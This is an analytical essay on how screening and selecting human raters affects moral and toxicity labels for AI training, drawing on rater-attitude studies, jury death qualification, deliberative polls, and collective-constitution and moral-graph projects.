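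Agreement screens can create this incentive, because a rater who loses work whenever she disagrees with the majority does best by giving the answer she expects from it. Her labels will then make the majority look larger than it is, and the developer may conclude that the question is easy.

Volunteers would have no financial stake, and the unpaid visitors in the study by Wallace and colleagues did well. But people who volunteer to correct a professor's job title probably just want the table to be accurate, whereas those who volunteer to judge advice about cochlear implants are more likely to have a cause, and so a stake in the answer.

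Changing the terms of payment would be better. A developer can pay for every completed label regardless of the verdict, and use attention checks with obvious answers to catch people who aren't reading. To measure how much the old terms mattered, it can tell a random half of its raters that disagreeing with others will never affect their pay or future work, and keep that promise. If those raters disagree with one another more often than the other half do, while passing just as many attention checks, fear of losing work probably caused some of the agreement.

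## How can a neutral-looking criterion favour one group or ideology?

The people who pass the five criteria may come mostly from one group or share one outlook, even though none of the criteria mentions race, sex, religion or politics and a developer could apply most of them without knowing anything about a rater's background.

A neutral-looking criterion can favour one group when people have unequal access to what it measures. Even a tenancy law test that works well can favour people who went to university, because they have had more chance to learn the answers. Requiring a free afternoon can also exclude some groups more than others. US courts excuse jurors who can't afford to miss work, and judges and lawyers often think this serves everyone's interests. O'Brien and Grosso (2025) report in *The Costs to Democracy of a Hegemonic Ideology of Jury Selection* that Anna Offit's research found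 these excusals remove a disproportionate share of people of colour.

A test can also measure different things in different groups. If a reasoning test uses difficult English, a low score suggests poor reasoning in a native speaker, but may only mean that a recent immigrant didn't know some of the words.

Finally, the trait itself may be more common among people with a particular ideology, as knowledge of hate speech is among anti-racist activists. Free training could reduce unequal access and a better test could correct unequal measurement, but neither would remove the link between the trait and the ideology.

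### How much of the change comes from the mix of groups?

Suppose a developer screens raters from two groups of equal size, A and B, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the screen | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Support the label, among everyone | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Support the label, among those who pass | 80% | 50% | 70% |

Twice as many people pass in A as in B, so A's share of the pool rises from a half to two-thirds. If the people who passed had the same views as the rest of their group, support for the label would rise from 55% to (2/3 × 70%) + (1/3 × 40%) = 60%. This 5-point rise is the composition effect, the change caused by selection altering each group's share of the pool.

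But in both groups, the people who pass are 10 points more supportive than their group as a whole. Support in the selected pool is therefore (2/3 × 80%) + (1/3 × 50%) = 70%. The developer can give the groups equal weight by counting each vote from B twice, which lowers support to 65%. This removes the 5-point composition effect but leaves a within-group effect of 10 points, because the people selected differ from others in their own group.

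These percentages strongly affect majority votes. If the developer draws panels of five at random from the original pool, a majority will choose the label 59% of the time. Drawing from the selected pool raises this to 84%. If the developer picks equal numbers of passing raters from each group, it is still 76%.

The two effects can be separated cleanly here only because passing is associated with the same 10-point difference in both groups. If support among those who passed were 90% in A and 40% in B, support in the selected pool would be 73.3%, and weighting the groups equally would again give 65%. Reweighting would then remove 8.3 points instead of 5, because A, the group whose share grew, is also the one where people who pass differ from the rest of their group.

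### Is the rest insight or ideological sorting?

The remaining 10 points could reflect insight, as the developer hopes, but the same figures could arise if the screen merely sorted people by politics. In a case of insight, the label might be that the landlord was wrong to keep the tenant's deposit, and the people who passed the screen might have noticed a clause in the contract that the others missed.

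Suppose half of each group is progressive and half is conservative, and that within each political camp, passing the screen is unrelated to a person's verdict. In group A, 90% of progressives and 50% of conservatives support the label. In group B, 60% of progressives and 20% of conservatives do. If progressives are three times as likely as conservatives to pass in each group, they make up 75% of those who pass. Support among those who pass is then (0.75 × 90%) + (0.25 × 50%) = 80% in A and (0.75 × 60%) + (0.25 × 20%) = 50% in B. These figures match the table, although the screen has not selected people who understand the dispute better.

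The developer could record raters' politics and compare raters who share an outlook. If those who pass the criterion then agree with those who fail it, it looks more likely that the criterion is sorting raters by politics. But some people may have become progressive because they learned how landlords treat tenants, and adjusting for politics would hide the effect of that knowledge on their labels. To tell whether the criterion selects for insight or politics, the developer needs evidence other than the labels, such as whether raters who pass notice more of the relevant facts.

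### Reflection tests

To select raters who think before answering, a developer might use the Cognitive Reflection Test, three arithmetic puzzles that Shane Frederick published in 2005. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Men score higher than women, on average, on cognitive reflection tests. Otero, Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Sex Differences in Cognitive Reflection*, combined 112 samples with 66,109 people and found an average gap of 0.39 standard deviations on numerical tests. They describe the gap as small, but a strict cutoff magnifies its effect. If scores follow a bell curve and a developer keeps the top fifth of a pool with equal numbers of men and women, about 25% of the men and 15% of the women will pass, so 63% of those selected will be men.

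On verbal tests, which have tempting wrong answers but need no arithmetic, the gap was only 0.10, and men would make up about 53% of those selected. This suggests that the numerical tests partly measure something other than reflection, but researchers disagree about what it is. Scores on reflection tests correlate strongly with numerical ability (0.62), yet some large reviews find no difference between men and women in maths achievement. Women report more anxiety about maths and less confidence in it. *Mathematical anxiety is linked to reduced cognitive reflection* examined anxiety in 328 psychology students, but all were women, so the experiment can't show that anxiety explains the gap with men. Comparing men's and women's anxiety scores is also risky, because *Mathematics–gender stereotype endorsement influences mathematics anxiety, self‐concept, and performance* found that answers to the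 anxiety questions were related to each other differently in men and women.

Otero and colleagues cite one study in which men's scores on the reflection test indicated mathematical ability, rational thinking and open-mindedness, while women's scores indicated only the first two. If that is right, a developer could use the test to find open-minded raters only among men. Otero and colleagues know of no other study on this question, and of none that has tested whether men and women with the same score perform equally well.

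People who score higher also tend to hold fewer religious and paranormal beliefs, with correlations between −0.15 and −0.33. By the selection formula from personnel psychology, keeping the top fifth of scorers would lower the pool's average on such beliefs by 0.21 to 0.46 standard deviations. If scores correlated at 0.2 with moral accuracy, it would raise the pool's average accuracy by 0.28 standard deviations. The screen could therefore change the pool's religious outlook more than its accuracy, which would matter a good deal for labels on euthanasia or abortion. It might also do some good, since Otero and colleagues report that high scorers are more resistant to stereotypes and prejudice.

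### Questionnaires about open-mindedness

Actively open-minded thinking includes considering other opinions, taking contrary evidence seriously and waiting for the evidence before reaching a conclusion. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) report that scales of this trait predict well who avoids reasoning errors and conspiracy theories. But researchers mostly measure it with self-report questionnaires, which Stanovich and Toplak warn can contaminate the results, especially in research on subjects such as ideology.

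In one well-known questionnaire item, respondents say whether people should always consider "evidence that goes against their beliefs". A churchgoer may take "beliefs" to mean her faith, while an atheist may think of his opinions about diet. The atheist may then score higher even if both are equally willing to reconsider an everyday opinion, such as their view of a landlord.

Nationality can affect the answers too. *The role of actively open-minded thinking* compared about 1,200 people in the United States and Switzerland. The Americans scored slightly higher, by 0.17 standard deviations. They were much more willing to agree that there is nothing wrong with being undecided about many issues, but in Switzerland the answers to that question were unrelated to the rest of the scale. The whole scale was also less reliable among the Swiss (0.62 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect). A developer who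 applied one cutoff in both countries would be comparing scores that don't mean quite the same thing.

*The Ideological Turing Test* proposes a behavioural measure in which people have to argue convincingly for a side they oppose, so nobody can pass simply by claiming to be open-minded. This test could also favour one group, perhaps political minorities, who hear the majority's arguments every day.

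### Raters' attitudes and toxicity labels

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured how closely toxicity labels follow raters' beliefs. They asked 641 people in the United States how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. The raters also answered questions about their attitudes, which correlated with how racist they found the five prejudiced posts:

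| Rater's attitude | Correlation with racism ratings |
|---|---|
| Believes hate speech does harm | 0.53 |
| Altruism | 0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| Supports freedom of offensive speech | −0.47 |
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |

Empathy is the closest of these to the sympathetic knowledge that Rawls required, so a developer might well select for it. Keeping only the most empathetic fifth of raters would raise the average racism rating by about 0.4 standard deviations. Some of that rise may come from insight, if empathetic raters better understand how a post feels to a Black reader. But empathetic raters may also be more likely to hold particular political views, and we can't tell from the correlation between empathy and racism ratings how much of the rise comes from each.

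The posts in African American English are a little more useful for identifying rater error. Raters who were more conservative or scored higher on racist beliefs tended to find these posts more toxic but the prejudiced posts less toxic, so they weren't simply more lenient. Most of the posts in dialect were plainly harmless (one was about buying flowers and a gift card). A rater who found them offensive had probably misread them, and that judgment doesn't depend on anyone's politics. Whether it is racist to ask why there is no white history month is more disputed, and a rater's answer may depend on what she thinks racism is.

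Excluding people with racist beliefs can favour one ideology, depending on how the developer measures those beliefs. Sap and colleagues used a scale that counts denial of racial inequality as racist, along with resentment of racial minorities. A screen based on this scale would remove bigots, but it could also remove people who only disagree about how much discrimination still exists.

Leaving the pool unscreened isn't neutral either. Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, gave anti-Black posts scores that were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs. Their second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, again linked racist beliefs to lower ratings of anti-Black posts, though more weakly.

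### Juries that have to accept the death penalty

American courts have used this kind of screen on jurors since the nineteenth century. In a trial that could end in a death sentence, the prosecution can ask the judge to remove anyone who says they could never vote for one, a practice called death qualification. Courts now also remove people who would always vote for death, but there are fewer of them. O'Brien and Grosso found that in 11 capital proceedings in Wake County, North Carolina, the court removed 192 Black and white prospective jurors for opposing the death penalty and 53 for always favouring it.

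Death qualification, which removes prospective jurors for opposing the death penalty, doesn't mention race, but it removes Black people much more often than white people. In Wake County, it disqualified 27% of Black prospective jurors and 12% of white ones. Gau (2021) studied 12 trials in Duval County, Florida, and found that it excluded Black people at more than twice the white rate. The ACLU's *Fatal Flaws Revealing the Racial and Religious Gerrymandering of the Capital Jury* (2025) cites a survey in Solano County, California, which suggests that it would exclude 37% of Black people and 20% of white people. The ACLU campaigns against the death penalty and commissioned Gau's study, but O'Brien and Grosso also found that death qualification excludes Black people more often.

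The racial mix changed less than these figures might suggest. Black people made up 18% of the Black and white prospective jurors in Wake County before the court removed opponents of the death penalty, and 16% afterwards. The screen changed the mix of opinion more, because it removed people of both races who could never vote for a death sentence. Adding more Black jurors who had passed the screen would not bring that view back. *Death Qualification in Black and White* (Lynch and Haney, 2018) describes the Black people who passed in Solano County as "entirely unrepresentative of their peers", as quoted by the Death Penalty Information Center, a non-profit critical of how the US uses the death penalty.

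The people who pass also seem to judge differently, and in *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986) the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether that mattered. An Arkansas jury had convicted Ardia McCree of murdering a shop owner but refused to sentence him to death. He argued that the screen had tilted the jury towards finding him guilty. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed in his dissent, citing research showing that people who pass are more likely to treat a defendant's silence as a sign of guilt, more hostile to the insanity defence and less worried about convicting the innocent. Capital Punishment in Context's *Death Qualification* reports another finding from that period, that juries chosen this way deliberate less thoroughly.

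The majority doubted the evidence, objecting that participants in the newer studies were not real jurors under oath and that only one of the six main studies had identified "nullifiers", people whose opposition to the death penalty would stop them judging guilt fairly. In that study, about 37% of the people the screen would exclude were nullifiers. Insight and sorting are just as hard to separate here, because the screen correctly excluded nullifiers but also removed many people who could have judged guilt fairly and tended to see trials differently. Marshall replied that studies had reached the same results after leaving nullifiers out.

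The Court then assumed, for the sake of argument, that the screen makes juries somewhat more likely to convict, and upheld it anyway. The ruling is therefore about what the Constitution allows. It doesn't show that screened juries are more accurate, and some of its reasons would not help an AI developer justify a similar screen for raters.

One argument was that the same 12 people could have ended up on the jury by chance. That is true of any single jury, but across many juries chance tilts some towards conviction and others towards acquittal, while a screen tilts them all the same way. A developer's screen for raters affects every label in a dataset, so its tilt doesn't average out.

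Another was that requiring a mix of viewpoints would leave judges with the "Sisyphean task" of balancing every jury by party, age and occupation. A developer can balance a pool of raters with a few lines of code, at least for traits it has recorded.

The Court's better argument was that Arkansas used a single jury to decide both guilt and punishment. Someone who could never vote for death couldn't decide punishment, even if they could decide guilt. A developer can rarely make this argument, because it can use different raters for different questions. For example, it might reasonably exempt people who refuse to read sexual content from labeling it. But if it then used only the remaining raters to judge advice about marriage, it could lose many religious raters who would have done that work well.

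### How to audit a screen

A developer could check any screen in four steps:

1. Compare pass rates by group.
2. Test whether the screen measures the same thing in each group.
3. Collect labels from people who failed.
4. Publish the verdicts with and without the screen.

**Pass rates** are the easiest to collect, but they need reasonably large samples. If 10 of 25 people pass in group A and 5 of 25 in group B, the gap could easily be chance. Broad categories can also hide the people most affected. In Wake County, death qualification removed 27% of Black prospective jurors overall but 36% of Black women, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. The developer should calculate the rates for the final pool as well as for the people it invites. The Florida Supreme Court rejected a challenge based on Gau's study in December 2025, partly because only the jury pool, not the jury itself,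 has to be a fair cross-section of the community.

Equal pass rates across groups don't rule out ideological sorting. If 30% of each of two groups passed, each group's share of the pool would stay the same, but most of those who passed in both groups could still be progressives. The developer will also miss disparities affecting any group it didn't think to record.

**Equal measurement** is harder to establish. Psychologists usually test it in stages, each stricter than the one before:

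| Stage | What has to be the same in both groups |
|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together |
| Metric | How strongly each question is tied to the trait |
| Scalar | The answers that people with the same level of the trait tend to give |
| Strict | The amount of random error in the answers |

The questions about maths anxiety failed at the first stage, but some tests pass all four. *The Translation and Validation of the 18‐Item Davos Assessment of Cognitive Biases* reports that an Arabic questionnaire about biased thinking did so for men and women.

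A screen can pass these tests and still be unfair. For example, an exam on tenancy law may measure legal knowledge equally well in everyone but exclude people who never had the chance to study it. The tests also can't show that the trait a screen measures improves moral judgment, or that it does so equally in both groups.

Labels from people who failed the screen show what it removes. In the example with groups A and B, the label is supported by 63% of those who fail and 80% of those who pass in A, and by 38% and 50% in B. The developer should ask both those who failed and those who passed for their reasons. If those who failed overlooked the clause in the contract, the screen may be selecting for insight. If they noticed it but gave it less weight, the two sets of people more likely differ in values. The developer should also separate people who couldn't follow the instructions from those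 who did the task properly and disagreed, as the Supreme Court wanted researchers to do with nullifiers.

It is better to collect the labels before anyone takes the screening test. The psychologist Craig Haney has argued that asking jurors about punishment before a trial suggests to them that the defendant is probably guilty. Similarly, a rater who has just answered 20 questions about hate speech may become too quick to see it. Even with the labels collected first, this step misses people who never applied, perhaps because the job advertisement asked for a master's degree. It also can't show whose labels are correct.

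A published comparison lets outsiders see how much the screen changes the verdicts. It should report each verdict for the full pool, for the people who passed, and for the people who passed with each group restored to its original share. In the example, these figures are 55%, 70% and 65%. Ghafouri and colleagues published a similar comparison, without the third figure, for harm ratings when they filtered out inconsistent raters.

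If a screen moves labels on housing to the left and labels on policing to the right, the average change may be close to zero, so the developer should also list the individual verdicts that changed. It should commit to the screen before seeing any labels. Otherwise it could try ten screens and publish only the comparison for the one that gave the answers it wanted.

The comparison will show readers that a verdict changed, but not whether it improved. It will include only the groups that the developer chose. The people who pass could share a bias that nobody has identified. This possibility is central to Estlund's "demographic objection" to giving educated people more political power.

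## Is it better to choose certain people or to improve conditions for everyone?

A developer who wants better moral labels doesn't have to screen anyone. It could give ordinary people better conditions, or collect ordinary labels and adjust them afterwards. Take the son who asks whether to move his mother, who has dementia, into a care home against her wishes. The developer wants to know how bad it would be, from 0 to 10, for an AI model to tell him to go ahead. It could find out in four ways:

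| Design | What the developer does | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Selected panel | Tests 1,000 applicants on dementia care and calibration, and keeps the best 10 | These tests pick out good moral judges |
| Improved conditions | Invites 100 people at random and gives them a weekend, a briefing and the best arguments on both sides | The briefing is fair, and deliberation helps |
| Weighted open pool | Lets anyone rate the reply, and counts some ratings more than others | The weights are right |
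| Statistical estimate | Asks 1,000 random people for a quick rating, quizzes them on dementia care, and calculates what they would say if they all knew the answers | People who learned the facts would come to think like those who already know them |

### Why better judges can give a worse average

Ten people who are better judges individually can still produce a worse average than 100 ordinary people. Suppose there is a correct rating. A group can miss it through bias, which pushes its ratings in the same direction on every question, and through errors that vary from one question to the next. If σ is the standard deviation of a rater's varying errors and ρ is the correlation between two raters' errors, the expected squared error of the average of n raters is:

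error = bias² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The formula comes from squaring the sum of the n raters' errors and dividing by n². The square has n terms that average σ², one for each rater, and n(n − 1) terms that average ρσ², one for each ordered pair of different raters. If the raters' errors are unrelated, the bracket in the formula is 1/n, so a hundred raters cut this part of the error to a hundredth. If they all make the same errors, the bracket is 1 and extra raters don't help.

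Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Selected panel | Mixed pool |
|---|---|---|
| Number of raters (n) | 10 | 100 |
| Spread of individual errors (σ) | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Bias | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Expected squared error of one rater | 1.04 | 1.53 |
| Expected squared error of the average | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The panel does worse because its members tend to make the same mistakes. If most of them are nurses, for example, they may all underestimate what leaving home would mean to the mother. The number of raters matters less. A mixed pool of 10 would have an error of 0.36, and enlarging the panel to 100 would only reduce its error to 0.35.

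The result is easy to reverse. The panel has the lower error if the mixed pool's bias is above about 0.50, as it might be if most of the public shares a prejudice about dementia. The panel also has the lower error if the errors in the mixed pool correlate at more than about 0.21, or if the correlation within the panel falls to 0.1, which would lower the panel's error to 0.23.

A developer can't tell which of these cases it is in, because it can't observe bias without an answer key. It can measure how much raters disagree on a question, but that only estimates σ²(1 − ρ), which is 0.70 for the panel and 1.30 for the mixed pool. The panel would look more reliable because its members agree more, even though its average is worse.

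Improving conditions can also increase the correlation. Suppose a weekend of deliberation reduces the mixed pool's bias from 0.3 to 0.2 and σ from 1.2 to 1.0. If everyone reads the same briefing and hears the same persuasive speakers, ρ might rise from 0.1 to 0.3, and the error would then rise from 0.25 to 0.35. A developer can reduce this risk by splitting people into small groups and giving the groups briefings by different writers.

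### Does diversity beat ability?

The best-known argument for mixed groups is a mathematical model of problem solving that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In their simulation, searchers look for the highest number on a circle of 2,000 random numbers. Each searcher has a rule, such as checking the numbers 3, 7 and 11 places ahead, and moves whenever one of them is higher. When one searcher gets stuck, the next takes over from there. Teams of ten randomly chosen searchers finished about two points higher, on a 100-point scale, than teams of the ten best. The best searchers had similar rules, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

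Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a random team drawn from a large enough pool will almost certainly beat a team of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that this theorem has almost no content. One of its conditions is that wherever a searcher gets stuck, someone in the pool can find a higher number. The "best" team also amounts to many copies of a single searcher, so a random team large enough to include every kind of searcher is bound to win. Thompson attributed the simulation's result to randomness, which computer scientists already knew was useful, rather than to diversity.

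Her criticism shows that this theorem is a poor reason to think diverse groups are better, though they may still be better. Applying the theorem to moral labels raises a further problem, because everyone in the model agrees on which of two numbers is higher, whereas raters disagree about which of two replies is better.

The model fits the search for relevant considerations better. A daughter who has been a carer might mention the broken nights, and a nurse might mention that a move can leave people with dementia more confused. Once someone has raised these points, the others can usually see that they matter. Coyne makes a related distinction between diversity and representation, and thinks that when raters supply evidence about harms, including a wide range of people is more important than matching each group's share of the population. The reason is the one standpoint theorists give. On that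 view, a developer might want its panel of raters to include three people with early dementia, even if a random panel of the same size would probably include none.

### What happens when a random sample deliberates

Deliberative polls are the most developed version of the second design. Organisers survey a sample chosen to resemble the public, give its members balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts. They then survey the members again and compare the results with those of a control group that didn't deliberate.

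*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes a large deliberation on climate and energy in 2021, with 962 American participants and a control group of 661. Participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. Some changes went against party lines. A majority of Republicans came to support serious action on greenhouse gases, and Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear power plants.

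Meta sponsored a similar event in October 2023 about how AI chatbots should behave, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 34% of the American participants initially wanted a chatbot to tell users that they were talking to a bot every time it answered. After deliberation, 19% did, while support for periodic reminders rose from 27% to 37%. Participants in all four countries also became more opposed to chatbots using people's past conversations without telling them.

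These changes look less dramatic when compared with the control groups. Out of about 36 proposals, participants' ratings moved significantly more than the controls' on seven in Brazil, eight in Germany and eleven in Spain. The climate event's figure of 66 out of 72 isn't directly comparable, because it counts changes between the participants' own two surveys and comes from a sample more than twice as large as any of these three.

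Chang and colleagues say that unchanged opinions are also worth noting, since participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. Likewise, a label that a rater keeps after a weekend of hearing objections is more informative than the same label from someone who chose it after six seconds.

Deliberative polls show that ordinary people will deliberate and that doing so changes some of their views. They don't show that the new views are better. They also combine information, discussion and expert answers in one event, so a developer can't tell which of these it would need to pay for.

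Organisers have continued to use the method for questions about AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event on the proposals in a Colorado law about automated decisions in areas such as housing and healthcare. The event had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with a control group for each sample. A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum whose corporate partners included Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as asking the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. The announcement gives no before-and-after figures, so it is unclear how much deliberation shaped these views.

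Participants in all these events discussed general policies rather than pairs of replies. Deliberation may be most practical for policies, because the Meta participants spent a weekend on 38 proposals and a developer may need labels for tens of thousands of comparisons. A deliberating sample could settle the principles, and other people could then label the individual comparisons.

### Estimating what informed people would say

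Political scientists have a cheaper method for estimating informed opinion. They ask a random sample of people for their opinions and test their knowledge. They then calculate how opinion varies with knowledge among people of similar age, income, sex and so on, and predict what everyone would say if they knew as much as the best-informed people like them. Researchers call these predictions "enlightened preferences".

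Here is a simplified version with invented figures for the care home question, in which younger and older adults each make up half the sample:

| | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Know the main facts about dementia care | 25% | 50% |
| Object to the reply, among those who know the facts | 80% | 50% |
| Object to the reply, among the rest | 60% | 30% |

An ordinary poll would find that 52.5% object. If the developer kept only the people who know the facts, two-thirds of them would be older, and 60% would object. The statistical estimate keeps the two age groups equal in size and assigns everyone the views of the informed people in their age group, so 65% object. This removes the composition effect, as reweighting a screened panel does, but it doesn't correct for any other difference between informed and uninformed people of the same age.

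Larry Bartels applied the method to six US presidential elections in a 1996 paper. He estimated that the average voter's chance of supporting a given candidate was about ten percentage points away from what it would have been with full information. Many of these errors cancelled out, but incumbent presidents still did about five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. Scott Althaus found similar effects on opinions about policy. These results are evidence that uninformed people's mistakes don't simply average out. The errors that remain correspond to the bias term in the formula above, which adding more raters can't shrink.

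The method's main weakness is the assumption in the last row of the first table. People who know a lot about dementia care may differ from others of the same age in ways the survey didn't measure. They may have chosen to learn about it because they already had strong views. In that case, teaching everyone else the facts wouldn't give them the same opinions.

Martin Gilens partly avoided this problem in 2001 by telling a random group of respondents facts such as that crime had been falling or that foreign aid was a tiny part of the federal budget. People told about crime became less keen on spending more on prisons, and those told about foreign aid became less keen on cutting it. He also found that knowing facts about a particular policy affected opinions more than general political knowledge did. A developer should therefore quiz raters on dementia care rather than on current affairs.

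A developer could check the estimates against a deliberating sample, as it could check a selected panel. It would calculate enlightened preferences for 50 questions, have a random sample of people deliberate on the same questions, and compare the predicted changes with the actual ones. If the changes match well, it could use the estimates, which are cheaper, for the remaining questions.

### Weighting an open pool

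The remaining design lets many people take part and relies on a rule to combine their answers. In jury learning, the developer chooses the makeup of an imaginary jury, and might reserve four of twelve seats for people who have cared for a relative, four for people over 75 and four for anyone else. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes software that draws many juries with this makeup, predicts each juror's answer from their past labels, averages the answers within each jury, and reports the median of those averages.

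The method makes the developer state whose views count and by how much, which a simple majority vote hides. It can also show how the verdict would change with a different jury. But it gives the developer no way to determine which jury is best. The imaginary jurors also can't learn from each other, so the method doesn't improve anyone's judgment.

Collective Constitutional AI weights by agreement between groups. Anthropic and a research organisation called the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 US adults to propose principles for an AI model and vote on one another's proposals. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a proposal:

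group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A proposal with 98% support in A and 70% in B has 89% support overall but scores only 0.69. Another with 86% in each group has less support overall but scores 0.74. The cutoff was about 0.72, so only the second proposal would get in.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to object that this process is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose govern the model. Because neither share can exceed 100%, a proposal needed at least 72% support in each group, so the larger group couldn't impose its view on the smaller one. But the rule protects only the groups that the software finds. People with dementia, for instance, would probably be scattered across both groups and have no veto.

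Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the one trained on Anthropic's on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the two did about equally well on tests of maths and general knowledge. This is good evidence that members of the public can write usable principles. The study had no selected panel, so it doesn't show whether one would have written better principles.

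Moral graph elicitation tries to find the best values without choosing the best people. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines a moral graph as a record of pairs of values in which participants consider one wiser than the other in a particular context. In the care home case, one participant might say that the AI should respect what the mother says she wants, and another that it should help the son find out what she is afraid of losing. If participants think someone who moved from the first value to the second would have become wiser, the graph links the first to the second.

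In a trial with 500 Americans, one question was about advice on abortion. Values from women who had sought such advice often rose to the top, although nobody had defined these women as experts beforehand. Letting participants judge the values is an attractive alternative to screening, because they can recognise an insight they wouldn't have had themselves. But they may also call a value "wiser" because it is closer to what they already believe. Their judgment would be more convincing if people who had started with the other value agreed.

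OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of public views on the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four replies to each of several prompts and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that this model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the document, so the 80% isn't purely a measure of support for the written rules. OpenAI changed some rules as a result and declined to change others. It also said that participants needed more context and more time to deliberate, so this was a diverse pool working under ordinary conditions.

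A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published the criteria that participants had written or rated for each prompt. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so an average from 16 people counts only twice as much as a single person's rating. This rule is generous to minorities. If one person writes a criterion and is the only one to rate it, a rating of 10 gives it a weight of 10, close to the weight of 12 for a criterion that 16 people rated 6 on average.

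A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict with one another. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the AI to explain the Islamic context and another wanted it to leave religion out unless the user asked. The short version included neither criterion. Hitzig and colleagues say that this version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants. The two versions still ranked new replies almost equally well, matching the crowd's order on 75% and 76% of pairs, so a developer who looked only at that score wouldn't notice that minority views had been left out.

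### How selection comes back

Three of the four designs are supposed to avoid choosing people for their traits, but people also select themselves. Meta's forum on chatbots lost most of its potential participants along the way:

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 16,344 | |
| Interested in taking part | 5,476 | 34% |
| Invited | 3,974 | 73% |
| Took part | 1,545 | 39% |

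The organisers caused the middle drop themselves by assigning 1,502 interested people to the control group. If they had invited everyone interested and the same share had come, about 13% of those interviewed would have taken part.

The event probably attracted people who already liked chatbots, although Chang and colleagues describe the participants as highly representative and the researchers weighted the results by age, gender and education. About 60% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the event, while the Pew Research Center found that only 18% of US adults had used ChatGPT in July 2023, and 23% in February 2024. Pew didn't ask about similar chatbots, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Such a skew would matter for the results because non-users were more cautious, for example about letting chatbots say offensive things. The gap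 between users and non-users generally narrowed during the deliberations.

The control group can't reveal this problem because its members had also said they were interested in taking part. A close match between participants and controls shows only that one group of volunteers resembles another. Low response rates are common in ordinary polling too. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* lists rates between 7.6% and 8.9% for surveys in 2026.

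Sometimes the organisers add a screen of their own. Huang and colleagues asked people whether they had read news about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, and excluded those who were unfamiliar with it. They added the screen because a pilot without it had produced poor data, even after they tried to teach participants about the subject. They assumed that it wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the same figure suggests that 42% hadn't, so even this small test of subject knowledge may have removed a large minority from a project meant to represent the public. OpenAI's study required participants to read English, which had a similar effect on a world scale.

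People also drop out. When Hitzig and colleagues invited the original participants back to test the criteria, 685 of about 1,000 returned. Those who come back probably have more free time, need the money more or care more about the subject.

Stanford's online platform for deliberative polls limits each turn to 45 seconds, keeps a queue of speakers and prompts people who have been quiet. This should prevent a few people from taking all the time, but a confident speaker can say more in 45 seconds than a hesitant one, and the others may find her more convincing. The developer could measure how far each group moves towards the views of its most talkative members. If groups do move that way and those members are mostly graduates, deliberation may have unintentionally given graduates extra influence.

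Finally, organisers decide which contributions to keep. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants submitted 1,127 statements and the moderators kept 275. Most of the categories they removed were uncontroversial, such as duplicates and nonsense. They also removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so. That was reasonable for writing a constitution, but it meant the final principles did not reflect what that person wanted.

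A developer can measure some of this hidden selection. It could ask everyone it contacts to rate three of the cases before they decide whether to take part, then compare the ratings of those who decline, those who drop out and those who finish. If the finishers' ratings already differed from the others' at that point, weighting by age and education hasn't made the sample representative.

### Testing people and conditions together

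None of these projects compared selected and unselected people under the same conditions. A developer could do that by assigning both kinds of rater at random to ordinary or improved conditions, then scoring them on tasks with a partial answer key. These could include predicting how people with dementia fare after a move, or judging the same case twice with different names. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

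| | Ordinary conditions | Improved conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random raters | 62% correct | 74% correct |
| Selected raters | 70% correct | 76% correct |

If the developer had tested selection only under ordinary conditions, it would have found a gain of 8 points. Under improved conditions, selection gains only 2 points, because random raters learn much of what the selected raters already knew. Improving conditions gains 12 points without turning anyone away. In this case, the developer should improve conditions first, then decide whether another 2 points are worth losing most of its raters.

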